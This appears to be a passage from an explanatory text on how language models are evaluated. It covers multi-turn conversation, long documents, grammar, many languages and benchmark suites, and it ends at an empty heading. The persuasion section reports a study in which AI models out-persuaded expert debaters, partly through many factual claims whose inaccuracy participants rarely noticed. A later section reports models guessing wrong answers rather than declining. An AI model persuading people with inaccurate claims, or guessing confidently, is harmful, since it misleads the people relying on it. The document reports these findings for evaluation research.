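A model tested on DREAM reads a finished dialogue, but someone taking part in a conversation has to reply before hearing everything, and each reply affects what comes next. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder this is by giving models the same tasks all at once and over several turns. For the version with several turns, they split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a user simulated by GPT-4o-mini revealed at most one piece per turn.

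In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then mentions that he makes 20 an hour, later that he wants 60, and finally that some melt. A model that answers as soon as it has two numbers will answer three hours and must then correct itself. The conversation ends when the model gives the right answer or the user has nothing left to reveal, so the model can still succeed after a wrong early guess.

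Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran every task ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model scored lower in conversation than with a single message, by an average of 39 percent. The table shows two of the strongest models.

| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, conversation | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
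| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table in words | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

The fourth task uses BLEU, so a score of 54.8 doesn't mean that nearly half of the descriptions are wrong.

Splitting the instructions meant rewording them, which could have made them harder. Laban and colleagues checked this by giving models all the pieces at once as a list. Models still scored 95 percent as high as they did on the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the fall.

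"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" attributes most of the fall in scores to unreliability rather than a loss of aptitude. For each task, it ranks a model's ten scores. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, close to the best run, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16 percent while unreliability more than doubled. The small loss of aptitude shows only that models could still solve most of the tasks occasionally, because four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong. On such a task, a model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that succeeds in two. Aptitude therefore doesn't show how likely a user is to succeed in a single conversation.

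### Why models do worse in conversation

Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it. When the user repeated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. That was still well below the 93.0 it scored with the original instruction, apparently because its earlier answers were still affecting its responses.

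Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all of a model's earlier replies in a conversation with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final reply again. Among 1,924 conversations marked right or wrong, this turned 303 of the 595 failures into successes and 195 of the 1,329 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69 to 75 percent. Earlier replies thus do harm on balance, but many contain work the model needs. Removing them made the results worse in tasks that involved writing code.

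Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the fall comes from the user and the model misunderstanding each other about what the user wants, rather than from a lack of capability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to hold back its answer until it had the information raised its score in conversation from 44.7 to 71.7 percent, so the model could learn the missing behaviour fairly easily. But noticing that a request is incomplete, and then asking or waiting, is a large part of conversational ability, and a model that has to be trained to do this did not have that ability before.

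Missing information seems to matter more than the number of turns, at least for the best models. *MARS-Bench* (2025) presented identical sports commentary as 20 turns or as one block of text. Most models did worse with the turns, but top models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro did lose about a third of its score when it had to work with incomplete requests in the experiment by Laban and colleagues.

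Some newer models do better, though the problem remains. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published by The Decoder, reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. In Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. Li and colleagues reran the test in September 2026 with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so results from the two studies are not directly comparable. In the rerun, Luna and Grok lost less than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek and Qwen, which are also newer than GPT-4o, lost more. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but Luna had the smallest loss, so a ranking based on single messages would not have shown which model lost the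 least in conversation.

### Conversations with real people

The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' study patiently gives one fact per turn, but real users change their minds, contradict themselves or give up. The researchers expect models to do worse with real users. The study's tasks also have results that can be checked, which many conversations lack.

Some tests therefore start from real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses exchanges that began with patients' medical questions, and a model judge scores each reply from 0 to 100. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so these drops are weaker evidence than the one Laban and colleagues measured on identical tasks.

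*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for undesirable behaviour, such as a flattering tone. The model under test receives a real conversation up to a certain message and writes the next reply, which Claude Opus 4.6 judges. Even the best of the 16 models, Grok 4.7, failed 20.1 percent of the checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 24.0 percent. Rankings on opening messages and on longer conversations correlated at 0.73, with large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to fourteenth, so the judge evidently did not favour its own replies by much. The later Opus 5.5 held its position far better.

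This method gives every model the same conversation, which makes the comparison fair. However, the user's next message is already fixed and can't respond to what the model wrote. Testing whether a model can repair a misunderstanding it has caused requires someone to reply to it during the test.

### Reading a book instead of a page

The average RACE passage has 322 words. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) includes artificial tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, about as much text as 300 RACE passages. Some of its other tasks have inputs nearly three times as long.

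The simplest long-document test hides one fact in a lot of unrelated text. A tester might insert the sentence "The blue key is under the third step" into a collection of essays and ask where the blue key is, which makes the answer easy to mark. *SCOUT* (2026) reports that leading models find such facts almost perfectly, and warns that this creates the illusion that long documents are a solved problem.

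Other questions depend on facts all over the text. To say how many characters in a novel leave their village before the war, a reader has to find every departure and work out when it happened. Even a very good fact-finder can fail here. If a model finds each relevant fact with a probability of 0.99, its misses are independent, and a single miss spoils the answer, then its chance of being right is

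0.99^20 ≈ 0.82 with 20 facts

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 with 100 facts

In practice, the model also has to recognise which facts are relevant. This is easy when the fact is about a blue key, but much harder when it is that a character "was never seen at the mill again".

Tests of this kind have produced much lower scores. The leading models of the time did poorly on *Oolong* (2025), which requires models to aggregate information from across a long input. PredicateLongBench tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others. Several models did quite well on the easier versions of its tasks, but performance collapsed as the difficulty increased. A score on a long-document test therefore means little unless the reader knows how many pieces of information each question requires.

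*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs reduce performance even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly. In *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about full-length novels, most models that could take in a whole book became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Some models also stopped following the instructions for formatting their answers, which are unrelated to the novel's difficulty.

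Questions about novels, like those in RACE, can sometimes be answered from general knowledge. A model may have been trained on reviews and study guides that describe the plot of a famous book, so a careful tester would also ask the questions without supplying the book.

Summaries of long documents are harder to mark than short answers, because the marker needs to know what the documents contain. Laban and colleagues used a task in which the model reads about twenty documents and writes a summary with citations. The score depends on how many of the expected points the summary covers and whether it cites the right documents for them. With complete instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 31.2 out of 100. This method can detect a missing point, but it does not measure whether the summary is clear or puts the most important point first.

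### Persuasion

A text can also be scored by its effect on the reader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this effect in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The score is the change in opinion compared with the control group.

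The human persuaders were 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had strong reasons to try hard. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned after coaching, during which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
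|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinion by about 13 points on average. No individual human persuader reliably matched them.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very closely.

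A reading test cannot show that a model could beat a champion debater, although models with higher reading scores may also be more persuasive. RACE has questions about an author's purpose and attitude, so it may show that a model recognises an attempt to persuade. But the model never has to persuade anyone itself, and its score doesn't depend on how quickly it answers.

The result also differs from the near tie in *This House Debates AI*. That study used an older model and asked spectators who had argued better, which isn't the same as measuring whether anyone changed their mind. Persuading people also doesn't mean informing them well. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). People casting preference votes may be no better at spotting false claims.

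In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

All the conversations were in writing, between strangers, and with paid participants. A friend or a door-to-door canvasser might do better than the human persuaders did here. The effects also faded. Among the people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

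## How can other languages, grammar and implied meaning be tested?

A model's mark for writing a letter or a summary does not show whether it can handle negation or any other particular feature of a language. SuperGLUE includes two extra test sets for such features, but neither counts towards the overall score.

### SuperGLUE's diagnostic sets

Experts wrote the first set, the broad-coverage diagnostic, for GLUE. The model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. Each item has tags for the features of language or facts about the world that it depends on. One tag is for downward monotonicity, the rule that a negative statement about a whole group also holds for its parts. For example, if nobody in the building owns a pet, nobody there owns a dog. But if somebody owns a pet, it doesn't follow that somebody owns a dog.

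When Wang and colleagues published SuperGLUE in 2019, models had already overtaken people on GLUE's main score. On GLUE's diagnostic set, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, models scored only 0.42, while people scored 0.80. Models had improved on double negation, but they did no better than chance on some other features, and items about downward monotonicity seemed to lead them to wrong answers.

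The second set, Winogender, tests for gender bias. Its items come in pairs that differ only in whether a pronoun is male or female, and the parity score is the percentage of pairs for which a system gives the same answer to both items. The table gives both scores for BERT in 2019 and for the five leading systems in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, the 2023 audit by Tedeschi and colleagues. The first column shows scores from a 0-to-1 scale multiplied by 100.

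| System | Broad-coverage diagnostic | Winogender parity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.0 | 97.8 |
| Vega v2 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 72.3 | 96.1 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 68.6 | 92.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 72.9 | 95.5 |
| People | 76.6 | 99.3 |

The leading systems other than Vega v2 scored 4 to 9 points below people. In 2019, the gap on the GLUE version was 38 points, but that version had three labels and SuperGLUE's has two, so the gaps are not strictly comparable.

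Vega v2's diagnostic score of −0.4 is odd for a model that ranked first on SuperGLUE. Both its diagnostic figures are identical to those of a very simple baseline in the SuperGLUE paper that only averages word representations. On Winogender, that baseline scored the same as a program that always gives the same answer, with perfect parity and 50 percent accuracy. Vega v2 scored 96.0 on RTE, which also tests whether one text follows from another, so its diagnostic figures, which did not lower its ranking, may well be placeholders.

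A high parity score also means little without high accuracy, as Wang and colleagues warn. BERT's parity score was 97.8, but its accuracy on the same items was 51.7 percent, close to what guessing would produce.

### Grammar in pairs of sentences

A model needs training on labelled examples before it can take the diagnostic test, which makes it hard to tell what the model already knew. Minimal pairs avoid this problem. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, so that one is acceptable and the other is not:

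- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

A language model can assign a probability to any sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model gets an item right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence than to the unacceptable one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Because the two sentences are otherwise alike, a difference in probability should reflect the grammar and not the topic or length.

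*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 English pairs of this kind, generated from templates and covering 12 areas of grammar. OpenAI's GPT-2, the best model tested, got 81.5 percent right, while individual people agreed with the labels 88.6 percent of the time. GPT-2 was nearly perfect on pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". It was weakest, at 70.6 percent, on limits to how questions can be formed, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?"

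Current models have caught up with people at choosing the better sentence in BLiMP pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 pairs that about 20 people had also judged. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7 to 95.3 percent of the pairs. A single person agreed with the majority of the others on 86.9 percent, and a panel of five on 93.4 percent.

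At this level, errors in the answer key matter. In 19 of the 348 pairs, or 5.5 percent, at most half of the people chose the sentence that BLiMP marks as acceptable. For example, only half preferred "James is pleasant to flee from" to "James is apt to flee from". A single human judge would have caught 47 percent of such pairs, but the three models caught only 9 to 20 percent. The models' high agreement comes partly from almost always choosing the sentence that BLiMP marks as acceptable.

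Having a model check test items costs less than hiring human judges, but it can discard good items that people get right and models get wrong. Tang and Qu had Gemini rate each sentence in BLiMP and in a similar test of Quebec French. Among sentence pairs that people supported, ten smaller open models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini flagged as faulty than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the open models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The filter hardly changed the order of the models, but it distorted their scores and any comparison with people.

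### Errors that models miss

One can also show a model a single sentence and ask whether anything is wrong with it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) did this in 30 languages for RWS TrainAI, part of a language-services company. Three linguists per language wrote sentences intended to fool models, and a sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five mid-range models. The test uses the hardest 100 sentences in each language, half of which contain an error. For example, the Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" ("We were supposed to go to Thailand") has the wrong ending on its last word, which should be "Thaimaahan". Knowing English would not help a model find this mistake.

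The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which SuperGLUE also uses for its broad-coverage diagnostic. If TP is the number of errors caught, FN the number missed, TN the number of correct sentences accepted and FP the number wrongly flagged, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, caught 78 percent of the errors and accepted 58 percent of the correct sentences. For 100 sentences that makes 39 errors caught, 11 missed, 29 correct sentences accepted and 21 wrongly flagged:

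MCC = (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) ≈ 0.37

The published figure, an average over languages, is 0.36. The median model scored −0.02, which is no better than guessing.

Burkert and colleagues conclude that models write fluently without having mastered the languages. But on a sample of errors that had not been selected for difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, up from 0.18 on the hard sentences. Leading models therefore catch most ordinary mistakes. The ones they miss are often mistakes that native speakers also make, which are common in the text that models learn from. The linguists who checked the hard sentences could see the labels, so the study did not measure how well people do on them.

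### What speakers mean but don't say

A sentence can be grammatical and still be easy to misunderstand. If someone is asked whether they are going to a party and replies "I have to get up at five", the listener infers that the answer is no. Linguists call such an inference an implicature. With irony, the speaker means something other than the literal words, often the opposite. "It's cold in here" can be an indirect request to close the window.

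DREAM tests implied meaning by asking what a speaker meant, but its answer options spell out the possible meanings. M-GATE has a task without answer options, in which the model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, translates the result back into English. Three small judge models receive both English versions and a note on what the original was meant to convey, and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived.

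In one sample sentence, the speaker says "I'm not saying he lied" and then points out that the man's figures don't quite match the source documents. The speaker is accusing him of dishonesty while leaving room to deny having done so. A version in which the speaker is "not formally accusing him of lying" but still mentions the mismatch scores 5. "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" scores 3 because the accusation is gone.

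Burkert and colleagues rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1 and reported results for the harder half of the sentences. The more than 50 models tested averaged 0.79 on plain sentences, 0.63 on a category that includes irony, hedging and indirect speech, and 0.62 on sentences that rely on unstated content, such as one calling a man "more of a Walter Mitty" than a Casanova. On the judges' original scale, 0.62 is about 3.5 and 0.79 about 4.2. The best model scored at least 0.83 even on the hardest sentences, where the average was below 0.5.

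The judges are reasonably trustworthy here. On a sample of 300 translations, their average mark correlated at 0.78 with that of three linguists.

The 0.63 is less clearly a measure of implied meaning, because the category also includes sentences about two people of the same sex, where the reader has to work out who did what. Burkert and colleagues found these especially hard and added more of them. In a typical failure, "she dismissed his concerns" becomes "the concerns were dismissed", which omits who was involved rather than an implied meaning. A model could also sometimes preserve a hint by translating it word for word both times, without recognising it. The task tests whether implied meaning survives translation, which is not quite the same as whether a model would take a hint from a user.

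### Translating a test or writing a new one

SuperGLUE is only in English. Translating it is the quickest way to get a version in another language, but some of its items would no longer work. WiC's item about "board", for example, relies on one English word having two meanings. In German, "room and board" is "Kost und Logis" and the boards nailed across the windows are "Bretter", so the translated sentences have no shared word to ask about.

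A translated item can also look sound but have the wrong answer marked as correct. English requires a plural verb after a plural subject, so "The boys walk" is correct and "The boys walks" is an error. In Turkish, the pair would be "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar", with a plural verb, and "Oğlanlar yürüyor", with a singular one. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, point out that both are correct. In the Turkish texts they examined, 84 percent of plural subjects that came before their verb had a singular verb. A model that had learned Turkish well would probably prefer the singular and be marked wrong.

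Translated knowledge tests show little about a person's command of the language, because someone who knows which planet is largest can answer that question in any language they can roughly follow.

Items written from scratch by native speakers avoid these faults, but they are expensive, and their scores are hard to compare across languages. If a model does worse on M-GATE's Polish sentences than on its Nepali ones, the Polish sentences may be harder. Scores on M-GATE's translation task can be compared because the English source sentences are the same for every language.

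To cover 101 languages, Jumelet and colleagues took real sentences from collections in which linguists had marked the grammar of each word, and had a program replace the verb with a form that doesn't agree with the subject. Before making the replacements, the program checked how consistently each language follows the agreement rule and dropped inconsistent cases, such as the Turkish plural. This produced more than 128,000 minimal pairs. However, the pairs test only agreement and favour Indo-European languages, where agreement of this kind is common.

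### Results by language

XTREME was an early comparison across languages, with tasks in dozens of languages from 12 families. In their 2023 audit, Tedeschi and colleagues noted that people still beat the best systems on all nine tasks, by 8 points overall, while seven systems ranked above people on SuperGLUE.

MultiBLiMP shows that a model's English score is a poor guide to how well it handles other languages. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of three open models got right, with languages grouped by how much text they have in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

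| Model | English | Most text (top 10% of languages) | Middle 30% | Least text (bottom 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.6 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 78.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 99.5 | 92.5 | 84.6 | 74.4 |

OLMo 2 has the highest score in English and the lowest in every other column. Since guessing scores 50 percent, a score of 74.4 is about halfway between chance and perfect.

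A large multilingual model is not always the best choice for a small language. Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a set of much smaller models, each trained on a single language. On the 70 languages Goldfish covers, its models averaged 93.8 percent, slightly more than Gemma's 93.2. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports a similar result for words like "ever", which are acceptable in "Nobody has ever left" but not in "Somebody has ever left". Across 33 languages, Gemma 3 27B did best, but versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 and 14 billion parameters did no better than Goldfish models trained on 100 megabytes of text.

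Agreement and words like "ever" are small parts of a language. M-GATE's translation scores cover more, and the differences are larger. These are averages over all the models tested:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese | 215 | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 310 | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003% | 0.74 |
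| Guarani | 6 | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Guarani has more than ten times as many speakers as Maltese but a far lower score. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese scores higher because it is an official language of the European Union, which produces large amounts of carefully translated text. Across all 29 target languages, the score correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl.

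The gap between the least-supported and best-supported languages is narrowing. From the oldest models in the study to the newest, the average for the ten least-supported languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the nine best-supported ones, not counting English, rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the ten least-supported languages, so a speaker of Guarani who chooses the right model could get better results than the averages in the table.

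### Dialects

M-GATE covers only languages with a settled written standard. Burkert and colleagues left out Kurdish, for example, because it has two standards and two scripts. This restriction makes the answers harder to dispute, but it excludes much of what people speak and write.

*QFrBLiMP* (2025) tests Quebec French, whose norms differ from those of France. Tang and Qu used 1,693 of its minimal pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers, and told the same three commercial models to answer as speakers of Quebec French. The models agreed with the majority on 90.3 to 91.4 percent of the pairs, about three to four points less than on the English pairs. A five-person panel's score fell by only half a point, from 93.4 to 92.9 percent. The two tests use different items, so the language variety may not be the only cause of these drops.

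One of the pairs contrasts "Les copinages ont occupé la moitié de l'émission!" with "Les plugs ont occupé la moitié de l'émission!" Both are complaints that plugs took up half the programme. Ninety-two percent of the Quebec judges chose the French word over the English loan, but only two of the ten open models gave the sentence with the French word the higher probability.

### Languages that nobody speaks

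When a model fails in a language with little text online, it is hard to tell whether it has seen too few examples or can't work from rules. Invented languages can test the ability to work from rules separately. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages in ordinary English and had models write in them, without giving any examples of the output they wanted. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine familiar patterns of words. The study used GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, which were all well behind the leading models of late 2026.

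In the first group of tasks, the models wrote three kinds of story: an ordinary English story, an ordinary story after a prompt that also listed letter pairs that are rare in English, and a story in a new language built from those pairs. The table shows what share of the letter pairs in a typical story were rare.

| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed in the prompt | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
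| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Llama 3 showed no reliable difference in its use of the rare pairs between the last two conditions, as would be expected of a model that merely echoed its prompt.

In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When they were also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs further from the original, although neighbouring words in normal text tend to be related.

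The third group of tasks required translating between invented systems while following 15 or more rules at once. For instance, the ending "-qw" marks the past in one system and the future in the other, so copying it changes the meaning. In the hardest task, the correct answer consists mainly of numbers and punctuation and shares no character with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues compared each answer with the key on a scale from 0 (no sequences of characters in common) to 1 (identical). Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, while OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

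These low scores are one reason Zimmerman and colleagues distrust established benchmarks. Models from the same families get 77 to 91 percent on versions of MMLU and do well on reading tests such as SQuAD. They argue that if those tests measured language competence or reasoning, the models should have done better on the invented languages, so the tests probably lack construct validity.

The scores alone don't show that MMLU measures the wrong thing. A model can fail a much harder task and still have earned its MMLU score, just as a student who fails a university exam may have deserved good marks at school. The study compares the models with random strings but not with people, many of whom might also fail to apply 17 rules in numbers and punctuation. The 86.4 percent MMLU score it cites for GPT-4o's family belongs to the earlier GPT-4.

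There is a better case that the models handle meaning. The correct answers are improbable as sequences of characters and make sense only in light of the instructions, and searches of eight large collections of training text found no sign of the tasks. So a few exact matches are enough to refute the claim that models can only reuse surface patterns, even if most attempts fail. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model may process a rule correctly and still be unable to write in such unfamiliar symbols. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim that the models reason or that they understand as people do.

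Familiar vocabulary still helps models a great deal. *ConlangBench* (2026) tested 12 models on translation between English and existing constructed languages, the category that includes Esperanto. The models appeared to draw on words they knew from natural languages. With further training, models could learn all eight languages with enough available text, though at different rates.

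## Do larger collections of tests close the gaps?

A test maker could fill the gaps in SuperGLUE, RACE and DREAM by adding a test for each missing kind of language use. In 2022, the BIG-bench project collected as many tasks as possible, while the HELM project planned its coverage in advance. Both covered far more than SuperGLUE, but neither could be used to identify exactly which abilities an item required. Newer methods try to identify these abilities for each item, which makes gaps easier to see but doesn't fill them.

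### Collecting tasks and planning coverage

Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, presented BIG-bench, a suite of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. The tasks range from logic and linguistics to guessing a film from a row of emoji. SuperGLUE's creators also asked colleagues for proposals but kept only a few. BIG-bench includes many more, so its coverage reflects what several hundred researchers found interesting, which is broader than one team's taste but still not a sample of how people use language.

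BIG-Bench's successors are much narrower. BIG-Bench Hard kept only 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced each of those with a harder one in 2025. Like the filtering of SuperGLUE's tasks against BERT, selecting for difficulty kept the suites useful for ranking models but made them less representative of language use.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM. They listed the kinds of text, task and language a model might have to handle, then chose 16 core scenarios from that list. These include SuperGLUE's BoolQ, news summarising, and QuAC, the conversational test that SuperGLUE's rules had excluded. For each scenario they wanted to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, and they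 were able to do so for 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. To measure robustness, for example, they added typing errors to the questions and checked whether the answers changed.

HELM also made models easier to compare. Before it, the average model had been tested on 17.9 percent of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96.0 percent for 30 models. They also listed what they had left out, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English and measures of trustworthiness, whereas readers of a SuperGLUE score have to work out its omissions themselves.

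HELM's later leaderboards are narrower too. HELM Capabilities, from 2025, has five scenarios and gives one score for each. Measuring more than accuracy is still useful, as recent results on guessing show.

### What accuracy hides

Because RACE and DREAM reward guessing, their scores can't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

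| Model | Date reported | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Late October 2026 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Late October 2026 | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Late October 2026 | Unspecified | 4% |

The first figure comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026). The settings differ, so small gaps would mean little, but the gap between 59 and 4 percent is large.

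Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59 percent, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times. The second has a rate of 4 percent, so it gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38 times. Although their accuracy is the same, someone asking about the dose of a medicine would much prefer the second, because only 3 percent of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 28 percent for the first.

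A model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate of 0, so the rate can't replace accuracy. These questions also test recall of facts, so they don't measure how often the same models would guess when a passage doesn't contain the answer. Astra was second in the firm's overall ranking in November, so a model can guess often and still place high in a combined index.

### Describing what each item demands

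Even with more tasks or measures, labels such as "reading comprehension" may not describe what the items require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in April 2026, instead proposes rating each item on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). Eleven scales cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. A separate figure, unguessability, shows how hard it is to get the item right by luck.

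The rubrics, which Zhou and colleagues publish in full, give three examples for every level. These are some of the examples for verbal comprehension:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Using a stick to reach a banana |
| 1 | Saying who was flying after reading that a bird was flying |
| 2 | Saying why a girl took an umbrella after reading that she saw dark clouds |
| 3 | Following an essay that says factories created jobs but "ironically" made life worse |
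| 4 | Working out what happened in a story told by several biased narrators |
| 5+ | Following a modernist novel that mixes memories, fantasies and present events |

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, with three people on each, and discussed the large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The raters worked on the project, so this result shows that people who know the rubrics well can use them, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders would agree.

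The next step is to measure a model's ability on each scale. Its score for verbal comprehension at level 3 is the share it gets right of the items rated 3 for comprehension and no higher than 3 for anything else. Plotting the scores for every level produces a falling curve, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If a model got 93 percent right at level 2, 75 percent at level 3 and 40 percent at level 4, its ability would be about 3.7.

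An ability measured this way depends much less on the mix of easy and hard items than an average does. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Meta's large model Llama-3.1-405B on knowledge of natural science. It got 62 percent of the relevant items right and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest items 500 times would lower its average to below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike the factors in a factor analysis, the ability also doesn't change when researchers add other models to the study.

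### The umbrella question on the scales

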